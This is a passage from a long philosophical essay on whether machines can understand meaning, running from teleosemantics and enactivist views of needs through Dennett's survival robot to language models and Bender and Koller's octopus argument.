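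Dretske had met a similar problem in 1986, in bacteria whose tiny magnets lead them down to mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die, and it is unclear whether they have misrepresented where the oxygen is or correctly represented the magnetic field. He answered that to misrepresent something, a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting it. The hen might also learn to run when she smells grain or sees the farmer's red coat. All these signs have grain in common, and she could always learn another. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that her learning ends when she dies, so the list of signs is finite. Dretske could reply that she might have learned more if she had lived. But this doesn't settle whether C is about grain, food or a meal.

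The Chinese room fails Dretske's test because its programmers connected the shape for hamburger to certain replies. Any job the shape has comes from them, just as the metal strip's job comes from its designers. A room that keeps scores does learn, but from the complaints of readers who dislike its answers. Hamburgers play no part in that learning, so the room's states would at best acquire the job of indicating what readers will accept.

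A machine that acted on hamburgers and learned from the results might do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Dretske's account would apparently allow an artificial system to have beliefs if it acquired the right history by learning. Some roboticists adopted his criteria. *Notes on Cohen, Oates, Beal and Adams* paraphrases their version as learning which inner tokens reliably go with things in the world and what to do when those tokens take on particular values.

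### Jobs inherited from ancestors

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, relied mainly on natural selection in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In her view, which she repeats in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, a thing's function depends on its evolutionary history, not on what it can do now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Healthy hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because it didn't help their owners' ancestors survive.

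Millikan works out what a signal means by asking what its users needed from it. David Papineau, who developed a similar theory in the same year, illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that give different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Running into a tree is the right response to a leopard, so the call that prompts it means a leopard. Millikan similarly holds that the state that makes a frog flick out its tongue means frog food, because flicking fed the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them.

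Unlike Dretske's account, hers does not require a reliable signal. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Suppose nine slaps in ten are false alarms. A needless dive wastes a minute, but ignoring a real warning may get a beaver killed, so beavers are still better off diving. The slap can therefore mean danger even though most slaps are false alarms.

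Millikan argues in *A Bet With Peacocke* that something entirely new can still have a function that comes from evolution. For example, selection favoured a mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to its background. If you put the chameleon on a new rug, its skin may form a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, and the function of that pattern is to match the rug. Similarly, a learning mechanism that selection favoured could give a function to a new thought, such as one about hamburgers, even though no ancestor of ours survived by thinking about them.

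The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case in 1992 to show that Millikan's account can give the wrong meaning. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On the theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would happily walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. It seems much more natural to say that the kimu likes red.

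Millikan accepted the surprising result. The philosopher Karen Neander avoids it by asking what the animal's senses evolved to respond to. The kimu's eyes respond to red and not to the absence of snorf, so the state means red. On her account, the frog's visual state is about something small, dark and moving.

All these theories explain why a state is about one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they are not usually theories of how we grasp or understand meanings. Even if Millikan is right about frogs, and a machine with a suitable history could have a symbol that is about hamburgers, that would not answer Searle's question of whether the machine understands the symbol.

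### Can the frog tell?

If a frog snaps at a pebble, Millikan would say it has made a mistake, because snapping helped its ancestors only when it brought them food. But the frog knows nothing about its ancestors. Bickhard argues in *Interaction and Representation* that both her account and Dretske's describe error only as an outside observer would see it. He says a state represents something to the frog itself only if the frog can detect when that state is wrong. Otherwise the frog could not use the error to guide its behaviour or to learn.

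Bickhard bases his alternative on action. A frog that sees a fly could flick out its tongue, but if it also sees a hawk's shadow, it could jump into the water. To choose, it needs internal marks that indicate which actions are available and what inner state each should lead to. He compares these marks to pointers in a computer program, which can direct the program to a routine without representing anything. If the frog flicks its tongue at a pebble, it does not enter the state that normally follows eating. The mark was false, and the frog's nervous system can use that failure to change what it does next.

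On this view, the frog represents a chance to flick its tongue and eat, rather than a fly. A toy block offers a child many such chances. She can look at it, chew it, throw it or drop it, and each leads to the others. Bickhard suggests that her grasp of the block as an object begins with this stable set of possibilities, which remains when she puts the block in a box but not when someone burns it.

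Searle's room fails this test because it never expects anything. But the notebook could have another column, and before handing out an answer, the operator could copy into it the shapes that should come back. When the next slip arrives, he compares the two and changes a rule if they differ. The room can then detect some of its own errors, and the operator still needs to know only shapes. Bickhard thought machines could have the kind of representations he described, so he had no general reason to reject such a room, although its expectations would be about slips of paper.

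Bickhard's demand also seems too strict in some cases. A woman who buys a brass ring and believes all her life that it is gold is still wrong. However, Bickhard asks only that an error be potentially detectable, and a jeweller could have told her that the ring was brass. But detecting the error becomes less her own achievement the more it depends on other people.

In other cases the demand may be too easy to meet. If a pellet of sawdust puts the frog in the state that normally follows eating, the frog will detect no error. The thermostat with the faulty thermometer had the same problem.

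### The man from the swamp

Davidson's lightning-made copy, known as Swampman, is a harder case for Dretske and Millikan than for Bickhard. Because Swampman has learned nothing and has no ancestors, Dretske's and Millikan's accounts imply that his thoughts are not about anything, and Millikan's implies that even his heart has no function. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that critics take it as obvious that he does have thoughts, and conclude that a theory based on history must be wrong.

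Dretske accepted that Swampman has no beliefs. He compared Swampman's internal states to counterfeit money, which may look identical to real money but has the wrong origin. Defenders of these theories can add that they are trying to discover what thoughts are, as chemists discovered what water is, so our reaction to a bizarre imaginary case is weak evidence.

That is a reasonable defence, but Dretske's account has an odd consequence. Swampman would begin to learn as soon as he got home. If he asked for salt at every meal and got it, some of his states would soon acquire functions of their own. His word "salt" might mean nothing on Monday and mean salt by Friday, though neither he nor anyone else at the table would notice a difference.

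Bickhard avoids this by defining function without history. A flame produces heat, which keeps it burning, so the heat serves a function for the flame now. The heart of a lion that had just popped into existence would likewise serve a function, because it would keep the lion alive. When Swampman puts his key in the door, he expects it to turn, and if it sticks he finds out at once that he was wrong. Searle would also have to say that Swampman understands English, since his brain has all the causal powers of the original. If Bickhard and Searle are right, understanding does not require any past feedback, though it may still require the ability to use feedback.

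If an engineer copies a trained robot's program into a new robot, the new robot resembles Swampman in that it has never been rewarded for anything. Unlike Swampman, though, it has its states because they worked in an earlier robot, much as a chick has a heart because hearts worked in its ancestors. Millikan could therefore allow the new robot's states to inherit their functions. Dretske would find this harder to allow if he insists that each individual must learn for itself.

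### What natural selection cannot favour

Searle thought of understanding as a biological product, presumably of evolution, but he also thought that a system of water pipes could in principle behave just as we do and understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that natural selection acts on behaviour. If an animal that understands and one that doesn't would behave alike in all circumstances, selection cannot favour the one that understands. Understanding then seems to give us no advantage, so it is unclear why we have it.

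Searle has two plausible replies to this puzzle. Natural selection can act only on animals that exist, and perhaps no mindless equivalent of a human being ever did. Understanding could also have a function in us even if something else could serve that function in another system. Haemoglobin, for example, carries oxygen in our blood even though octopuses use a different molecule for this.

But if water pipes could do the same work, Searle can't claim that anything we do could only have come from understanding. Rewards also act on behaviour, so on his view a long history of them could produce a system that performed perfectly and understood nothing. Dretske would say that this history had given the system's states content, while Searle would say it only explained what caused them.

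### How fast must a mind be?

A correction is useful only if it arrives in time. If the operator needs a billion steps to answer the slip about the fire and performs one step a second without stopping, he will take about 32 years to finish.

In "Fast Thinking" (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Dennett argued that a creature must notice what matters around it quickly enough to look after itself. One that is too slow is "not practically intelligent", no matter how complicated it is inside. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), where he imagined a computer made of water buckets. He held that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking or consciousness.

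Maudlin seems right that slowness does not rule out understanding. A man who plays chess by post and takes three days over each move still understands chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Dennett's claim was about practical intelligence, which depends on the surroundings as well as the thinker, so a pace that works for postal chess would fail in traffic.

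Slowness may still affect our judgement of the room. In a 1990 criticism of Searle, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined a man waving a magnet in a dark room. He sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves, but he would have to wave the magnet hundreds of trillions of times a second to produce visible light. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that Searle makes a similar mistake by slowing the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

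Searle could respond by speeding the operator up. If the operator performed a billion steps a second, he would answer as quickly as a native speaker, but it is hard to see how speed alone would teach him the Chinese word for hamburger. That defends Searle's claim about the operator, but the Churchlands and Pinker were talking about the whole system. We have no experience of such systems, fast or slow, so our confidence that they don't understand has little basis.

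### Kittens, infants and video calls

In most real learning, contact with the world and feedback come together. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein partly separated them in an experiment with ten pairs of kittens. They kept eight pairs in the dark until the kittens were 8 to 12 weeks old. The other two pairs had earlier seen light, but only while unable to walk about. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, harnessed to a bar. The bar carried the other kitten in a small gondola, which moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both kittens saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten could change what it saw by walking.

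The walking kittens learned to put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and to blink at approaching objects. Held and Hein also tested them on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The walkers stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials. The passengers did not put out their paws or blink, and they chose between the sides roughly at random. Held and Hein retested passengers from the dark-reared pairs after letting them run about in the light for two days, and found that they behaved normally.

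Light from the stripes reached the passengers' eyes, but this contact with the world was not enough for them to learn to guide their movements by sight. This supports Bickhard's emphasis on action. The passengers may still have seen the drop without knowing how to use what they saw, so the result does not show that they were blind. It would also take much more evidence to extend the finding from placing a paw to understanding a sentence.

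Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003) studied how infants learn the sounds of a language. Sixteen American nine-month-olds had twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. Another sixteen had similar sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the infants could hear the difference between two Mandarin consonants that English speakers find hard to tell apart. Those who had attended the Mandarin sessions were right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for those who had attended the English ones. A further 32 infants got the same Mandarin material from recordings, half with pictures and half with sound only, and did no better than the English group.

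The recordings contained the sounds, so the infants must have needed something else from the live speakers. It may have been the speakers' responses, but live people also hold an infant's attention better. Learning to tell two consonants apart is also different from learning what a word means, and Searle's operator can already tell the Chinese shapes apart.

Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff (2014) came closer to isolating feedback. They tested whether 36 children aged 24 to 30 months could learn invented verbs. An adult taught a third of the children in person and a third by video call. The rest watched a recording of an adult's video call with another child. The adult in the recording asked questions and paused for answers, but she was responding to the other child. The researchers then said a verb and measured which of two filmed actions each child looked at longer.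 Children learned the verbs in person and by video call, but not from the recording.

The screen therefore did not prevent the children from learning. The result is good evidence that responsiveness helps toddlers learn words, but with only twelve children in each group, it cannot show precisely how much. An adult who laughs or answers at the wrong moment may also confuse a child, so the children may have learned poorly from the recording because it gave false feedback rather than none. They also already knew many words, and had been running and jumping for months before they were taught a new verb for an action.

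None of the three experiments tested whether someone can understand language without such feedback. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak but understood English. His case shows that understanding a language does not require practice in speaking it. Nobody could have corrected his speech, but his family could still see whether he did what they asked, and he could see whether what they told him turned out to be true. It would be unethical to run an experiment that took away this feedback as well.

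## Needs of one's own, 1984 to 2026

The kittens, infants and toddlers in these experiments had needs, such as hunger, that the researchers did not give them. A robot might also learn by moving about and seeing what happens, but its engineers would have to decide what it should learn. Defenders of the goals objection think this difference matters more than anything a robot could gain from cameras or practice.

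In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed that a very simple machine can look as if it wants things. He described a cart with two light sensors at the front and a separate motor for each back wheel. Each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side, so a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster. The cart veers right, away from the lamp, and slows down once it is in the dark. It seems to be afraid of light. If the wires are crossed, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it, as if attacking, though few people would think the rewiring had replaced one feeling with another.

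### Whose thirst is it?

Braitenberg's carts have no learning and very little internal structure, but Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, deny that better sensing, acting and learning would be enough to give a robot wants. They discuss a robot by Domenico Parisi that has one input for hunger and another for thirst. These inputs affect where the robot goes, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying the robot wants to drink is only a metaphor, and a misleading one. Renaming the thirst input would not change anything the robot did.

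Another of their examples is an imaginary robot that moves around on a table without stopping or falling off. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who invented it, counted it as cognitive because it acts on what it senses to stay within limits. Froese and Ziemke add the limit that the robot must stay on one half of the table. It now fails whenever it crosses the middle, but this matters only to the experimenter. Even breaking in a fall off the edge needn't be bad for the robot, since we don't usually think that breaking is bad for a cup.

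Froese and Ziemke thought that learning from rewards would not give a machine needs of its own, because a reward is one more signal whose importance somebody else has decided. Dreyfus similarly complained that a programmed goal is not a need. By 2007 he had concluded that a machine would need a detailed model of a body and motives like ours, and he thought nobody could build one. Froese and Ziemke were more hopeful, because they thought a much simpler body might be enough if we knew which features of a living body make things matter to it.

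### The argument from living things

They took their answer from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had criticised the idea that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own. A torpedo exists whether or not it is running, but an organism exists only through its own continued activity. You can switch a robot off for a month and then switch it on again, but a mouse that goes unfed for a month dies and cannot be restarted.

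Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist, and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on robots and the philosophy of mind, developed this into a theory of what makes a world meaningful to a creature. With Froese and Ziemke's additions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Things can be good or bad for a system itself only if its own activity keeps it in existence, and this activity could fail.
2. A system has goals of its own, and makes sense of its surroundings, only if things can be good or bad for it.
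3. Living things keep themselves in existence in this way, and existing robots do not.
4. So existing robots have no goals of their own and make no sense of their surroundings, however well they sense, act and learn.

To apply this to Searle's room, one must add that nothing can understand a language without making sense of its surroundings.

A cell is an example of what premise 1 requires. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane around it, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana called this self-production "autopoiesis". In Varela's example, bacteria swim towards sugar, which is food only because they can use it to stay alive.

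Self-production alone gives a creature a crude point of view, because a cell is either alive or dead, and anything that doesn't kill it is as good as anything else. Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, which he called adaptivity. The creature must register that it is nearing the limit of what it can survive, and act in time. Suppose a cell dies at 45 degrees. If it swims away when the water reaches 40 and is still warming, then 40 is already worse for it than 20. If it stays put until it dies, its behaviour doesn't distinguish the two temperatures. Froese and Ziemke hold that making sense of the world requires both self-production and adaptivity, and they expect to find other requirements.

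Premise 1 is the hardest to accept. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that a meaningful point of view does not follow logically from precarious existence, and they ask readers to judge the claim by how well the whole theory fits together. That is a fair way to defend a theory, but it gives people who already think robots can have goals little reason to change their minds.

Bickhard's flame is also a problem because it keeps itself burning. Adaptivity rules it out, since a flame does nothing to avoid a draught. But a robot vacuum cleaner seems quite adaptive, because it returns to its charger before its battery runs flat. The theory needs both features, and it is not obvious why having both should make a system care about anything when neither does so alone.

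*Living systems* raises a similar objection from within biology, arguing that although organisms and their environments affect each other in a distinctive way, this does not justify describing organisms as having purposes. Maturana and Varela themselves wrote in the 1970s that living systems have no purposes. Maturana kept this view, but Varela had changed his mind by 2002, when he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms really do have purposes.

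Even if organisms have purposes, survival explains only some of ours. A hunger striker may want political change badly enough to die for it. Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that habits might also give a robot something of its own to preserve, because a habit lasts only while the behaviour it produces renews it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama similarly look for goals in how a creature's skills depend on one another. Their main example is an infant who has found a toy several times under one cloth, sees someone hide it under another, and still reaches for the first. They treat this mistake as a clash among the infant's own goals and habits of movement, so they can explain why it is a mistake without appealing to evolution. If this is right, a robot might have goals of its own without a metabolism.

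### Machines with something to lose

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built an early machine of this kind in the 1940s. His homeostat had four connected units, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the middle of its range. When a needle swung too far, a switch kept changing that unit's electrical settings at random until the needles settled. The machine could therefore recover from disturbances that Ashby had not planned for.

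In 2000 Di Paolo tried something similar with a simulated robot. According to *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, he was copying in miniature a 1962 experiment in which a person adapted to wearing distorting spectacles all the time. The robot resembled one of Braitenberg's carts, but a small neural network connected its two light sensors to its two wheels. An artificial neuron's connections changed only while its activity was outside certain bounds. Di Paolo bred these networks over many generations, keeping those that steered the robot towards lights and whose neurons stayed within bounds.

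He then swapped the left and right sensors, which had not happened to any of the robot's ancestors. The robot drove away from lights. This pushed its neurons out of bounds and their connections changed. In the successful cases, the robot eventually began to approach lights again. Nobody had programmed it to cope with swapped sensors or selected it for doing so.

The state of the robot's neurons sets off the changes, though the robot looks as if it wants light and has found a new way to get it. The neurons could in principle settle down while it was still driving the wrong way. In 2008, Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka tried to strengthen the link between settled neurons and moving towards the light. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven made a more basic complaint about such work, that designers had picked arbitrary values and labelled them "homeostatic", after the process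 by which a body keeps its internal states within limits compatible with life. Nothing the robot did could damage its own working. At most, its designer discarded the worst performers, "a fact that was not appreciated by the simulated agents themselves".

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, both neuroscientists, had already proposed an alternative in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these were. They suggested building machines from soft materials, with self-preservation as the machines' overarching goal. A soft skin full of sensors could register a small tear long before the damage became serious, whereas a steel arm might register nothing until it broke. They thought such machines would have equivalents of feelings. Science News' *A will to survive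 might take AI to the next level* quotes their view that today's robots do not represent their own internal state in a way that would let them experience it. Searle would reply that a robot can represent damage without experiencing anything, as a car's warning light does.

The machine that Man and Damasio built with Hartmut Neven of Google was much simpler, a neural network that learned to name pictures such as handwritten digits. After each picture the network adjusts its connections, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. If the rate is too low, the network cannot keep up when the right answers change. If it is too high, each new picture wipes out what the network learned from earlier ones. Man and colleagues made the digits 0 to 4 lower this rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, such as every hundred pictures, the network could "ingest" a digit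 or reject it.

If the rate is 0.005 and the network classifies the next digit as a 7, for example, ingesting that digit would raise the rate to 0.0055. The network tests both rates on its last hundred pictures. If it would classify 70 of them correctly at the old rate and 74 at the new one, it ingests the digit.

The researchers then kept swapping the names of digits. After one swap, every picture of a 0 counted as "nine" and every 9 as "zero", which also reversed their effects on the learning rate. An ordinary network with a fixed rate was slightly more accurate when there were no swaps. When names were swapped every hundred pictures, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while the network that controlled its own rate continued to improve. The researchers found the same pattern with pictures of clothes. They did not compare their network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates,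 so it is unclear whether vulnerability is a better way to get this flexibility.

It is also unclear how vulnerable the network was. Man and colleagues describe it as having "skin in the game", because if it misreads a digit it may misjudge what the digit will do to it. But in the algorithm as printed, the learning rate moves in the direction the network predicts, whatever the digit really is, so a misread digit has the effect the network predicted. A better design could correct this, but the network would still set its learning rate by how often it gave the names the researchers had decided were right. It would also still exist at the worst possible learning rate, so it would not meet premise 1.

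Froese and Ziemke had expected this difficulty and called it the hard problem of their approach. If an engineer builds a robot and gives it a need, the engineer has determined what the robot is. They wanted engineers instead to create conditions in which an agent would form and maintain itself. They thought that even simulated evolution could not do this, because it selects among individuals that someone has already specified. They also noted that researchers disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing.

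### What Seth's case is about

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gave a fuller account of why life might matter in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Searle called his view that brains cause minds as stomachs cause digestion "biological naturalism". In 1980 he could not say which of the brain's causal powers mattered, and Seth proposed some candidates.

Seth questions whether consciousness is a matter of computation. You can copy a program from one computer to another because what it does is largely separate from what the machine is made of. Seth argues that what a brain does can't be separated so cleanly from what it is made of. A neuron may change its own structure when it fires, and it has to keep itself alive the whole time. He thinks that the brain's most basic job is to predict and control the condition of the body, including its heartbeat and blood chemistry,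 and that emotions and the feeling of being a self grow out of this. He concludes that artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current path, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

Seth's conclusion is about consciousness, which he separates from intelligence. He does not argue that only a living thing could know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. That argument would need the further premise that understanding has to be conscious. Searle came to hold something close to this premise, but a critic could accept everything Seth says about feeling and still think that a machine with no feelings could understand a menu.

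### Caring about being right

In 1979, Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. He later changed his account of what giving a damn involves. In "Truth and Rule-Following", the last essay in *Having Thought* (1998), he argued that thinking about objects requires commitment to the standards that make them the objects they are.

Haugeland often used chess to explain this, and the following example is similar to his. Two friends notice during a game that both of White's bishops are on dark squares, although all eight white pawns are still on the board. Legal moves could not have produced this position. If the friends are really playing chess, they will not accept it. They will go back over the game to find out who moved a bishop wrongly, and if they can't, they may have to abandon the game. Haugeland thought that if they didn't care, the pieces would be only bits of wood, because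 being a bishop depends on players who insist that bishops move according to the rules.

Haugeland thought science worked in much the same way. A physicist who gets an impossible result first checks her instruments and then her calculations. If the result still stands, she may have to give up a theory she has spent her career on. In his view, her thoughts can be about the world because she holds herself responsible for getting it right and is willing to give up even that theory.

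Haugeland's account handles the bored translator better, since she does not care about any dish on the menu but does care whether "duck" is the right word. Searle's room will give contradictory answers about hamburgers if its rules prescribe them, and nothing in it will reject them. But an engineer could add rules for finding contradictions and revising whatever caused them. Haugeland would have to say what a machine that did this thoroughly would still lack. He could say that it had nothing of its own to give up, but then he would have to explain why a physicist loses something by revising a theory and the machine does not.

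Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, built on Haugeland's work in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished "reckoning", the calculation and classification that computers do extremely well, from "judgment", in which a thinker takes responsibility for being true to the world. A program that reads medical scans may confidently report that a patient has two hearts. A doctor would suspect the scan, because she knows there is a patient apart from the picture and cares what is the matter with him. Cantwell Smith thought that a system can be about the world only if it recognises the difference between its representations and what they represent, and cares about that difference.

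He credited the neural networks of his day with handling the messiness of the world better than older programs. But he argued that neither they nor any of the successors people had proposed by 2019 would lead to judgment. A program might learn to doubt a scan without caring about anybody, so that ability alone cannot establish that a system has judgment in his sense.

Varela's bacteria have needs, but they do not question whether something is really sugar. A mathematician may care a great deal about whether a proof is correct, even if nothing in her life depends on it. Building a machine that had to keep itself alive would therefore not be enough to give it Haugeland's kind of commitment, and an engineer might conceivably produce that commitment in a machine that did not have to keep itself alive.

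### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett thought critics who object to borrowed goals had overlooked where ours come from. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) begins with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Accepting a worthless metal disc is a mistake. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins had the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. If its new owner chose it to detect quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what counts as an error depends on what people use it for. Searle and Fodor would agree about the machine, but Dennett thought the same was true of people.

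He asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You can have yourself frozen until 2401, but something has to protect your capsule until then. A building could not move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and compete or ally with other people's robots. You will be unconscious, so it must make its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon you.

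If machines can have only borrowed goals, this robot's goals are all borrowed from your wish to survive. But Dennett points out that, according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, we are survival machines for our genes. We have brains that make plans because such brains helped preserve our ancestors' genes. If the robot's goals are not really its own because it exists to preserve you, then ours are not really our own either. Dennett accepts that all aboutness is derived in this way.

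Dennett admits that the cases differ in that you planned the robot but nobody planned us, since genes cannot think and natural selection has no foresight. Searle can make more of this difference than Dennett allows, because you can give the robot a purpose of your own, while natural selection has no purposes to give. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* also challenges the biological plausibility of the comparison. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he had been astonished to see philosophers dismiss the idea as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But a philosopher can accept the biology and still deny that being a product of selection is like being somebody's tool.

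Dretske gave a different reply in a letter to Dennett. Dretske thought that the robot's meanings would all be borrowed on its first day, but that it could acquire its own by learning. Dennett answered with Fodor's objection that nothing marks the point where learning ends and errors begin to count. He also described a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn anything. Dennett thought that this behaviour already had a meaning for the bird, whether or not the bird could reflect on it.

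Dennett's robot seems a good answer to the complaint that someone else chose a machine's goals. Where a goal came from does not settle whose it is now, since a woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm may want to run it as much as anyone could. But the robot is a much weaker answer to the complaint that nothing is good or bad for the machine. Jonas would point out that the robot remains the same robot after its power runs out, whereas the person in the capsule would die if thawed at the wrong time.

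### A symbol for "low battery"

Searle could put his operator inside Dennett's robot too. When the voltage drops, the operator receives a slip with a Chinese symbol that means "low battery". He looks it up and hands back other symbols, and the robot drives to a charger. He does not feel hungry or relieved, and he treats the slip like one about the weather.

If the battery also ran the pump that supplies his air, he would be no better off than he was with the slip about the fire, because he still wouldn't know which slip to worry about. This is a reason to doubt that an engineer could produce understanding just by making a machine fragile.

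The example does not show that the whole robot lacks needs, for the same reason that the operator's ignorance did not settle the robot reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland himself argued in 2002 that someone who consciously carries out the steps of another mind is only its implementer, so that person's failure to understand is irrelevant. Haugeland could therefore reject Searle's argument while still holding that computers don't care.

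Another answer, from Varela's followers, is that the operator can work out on paper how a cell repairs its membrane, but his calculations will not produce a membrane. If understanding depends on actually making and maintaining oneself, he cannot reproduce it by following rules. This protects the argument from living things against Searle's thought experiment, but anyone who gives this answer must agree with Searle that no program is enough by itself.

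Explaining meaning by wants also risks circularity, which led Fodor to keep the farmer's aims out of his theory. Wanting a hamburger is already about hamburgers, so wants cannot explain how anything comes to be about something.

Defenders of the goals objection can avoid this by starting with needs, because a need does not have to be about anything. A plant needs water without having any thoughts about it. But this makes it harder to explain how needs could give rise to meaning. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C for centuries before anyone had the idea of a vitamin, and many of them wanted fresh meat or to go home. Something has to connect a need to a state that represents what would satisfy it. Learning or natural selection might do so, but then the theory faces the same difficulties that Dretske and Millikan had in saying exactly what such a state represents.

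### Someone who stops caring

If caring is necessary for understanding, a Chinese speaker who stopped caring about anything should stop understanding Chinese. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients who came fairly close to caring about nothing. After damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, they hardly did anything of their own accord. But they became active when someone prompted them, and their intellectual abilities were normal.

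These patients make it hard to believe that understanding a sentence requires much active concern at the time. It may still require some, since a person who responds to a question may care slightly about answering it. The patients also do not count against the argument from living things, because their bodies were still keeping themselves alive.

The patients had also spent decades wanting things before they fell ill. Someone who learned the word for hamburger while hungry may still know what it means after losing all interest in food, just as Henry Molaison kept his English after losing the ability to form new memories. To test whether people need to care about things when they first learn a language, we would have to find someone who had learned Chinese without ever wanting anything, and it is hard to see how such a child would have learned to talk.

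## Language models trained on text, 2020 to 2026

Language models come closer than any child could to learning Chinese without wanting anything. Some were trained only on text, so they also learned it without any contact with the things it describes. They are a better test of the isolation objection than an imaginary room, because researchers can check what a model gets right and examine its internal workings. The leading models of 2026 also take in images, so much of the evidence about text alone comes from older models.

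### A rulebook nobody wrote

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. As Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, these estimates also give the probability of a whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For three tokens:

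P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Suppose a training text contains "The hamburger was burnt, so he left". The model gives "left" a probability of 0.20 after "he". Its penalty is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. If the probability of "left" rises to 0.25, the penalty falls to 1.39. The procedure repeats this over a very large amount of text. To write something new, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

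Searle's operator could do this arithmetic by hand. If the model had 100 billion weights, each token would take him roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions, or about 6,300 years at one a second. He would end up with a number that stands for a Chinese character, but he would not know what the character meant. Searle made a similar point about neural networks in 1990, when he imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one artificial neuron without learning any Chinese.

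A language model's rules have a different origin from those in Searle's story, where people who know Chinese write the rulebook. Engineers who know no Chinese can train a model that writes Chinese well. The model's rules also do not store an answer to every question. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, sequences of ten words, far too many to list, and a model can continue sequences that never occurred in its training.

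The model also turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusts the list to suit the surrounding words, so it doesn't work only with fixed symbols. Schüle's example is "play", which gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". Words used in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors.

This doesn't affect Searle's argument, because the operator can follow rules blindly wherever they came from, but it does change how the isolation and feedback objections apply. Training corrects the model's predictions against the next word somebody wrote, not against actual hamburgers. The model is connected to hamburgers through the millions of people who have written about them, rather than through a few programmers.

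### The octopus and the library

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who both study language and computation, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone is not enough for understanding. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They defined form as whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate, meaning is a set of pairs:

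M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller argued that understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the host to shut the window, and a host who understands her will realise this. Text contains the expressions without the intentions, so they held that a system trained only on text cannot learn which intentions go with which expressions.

They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

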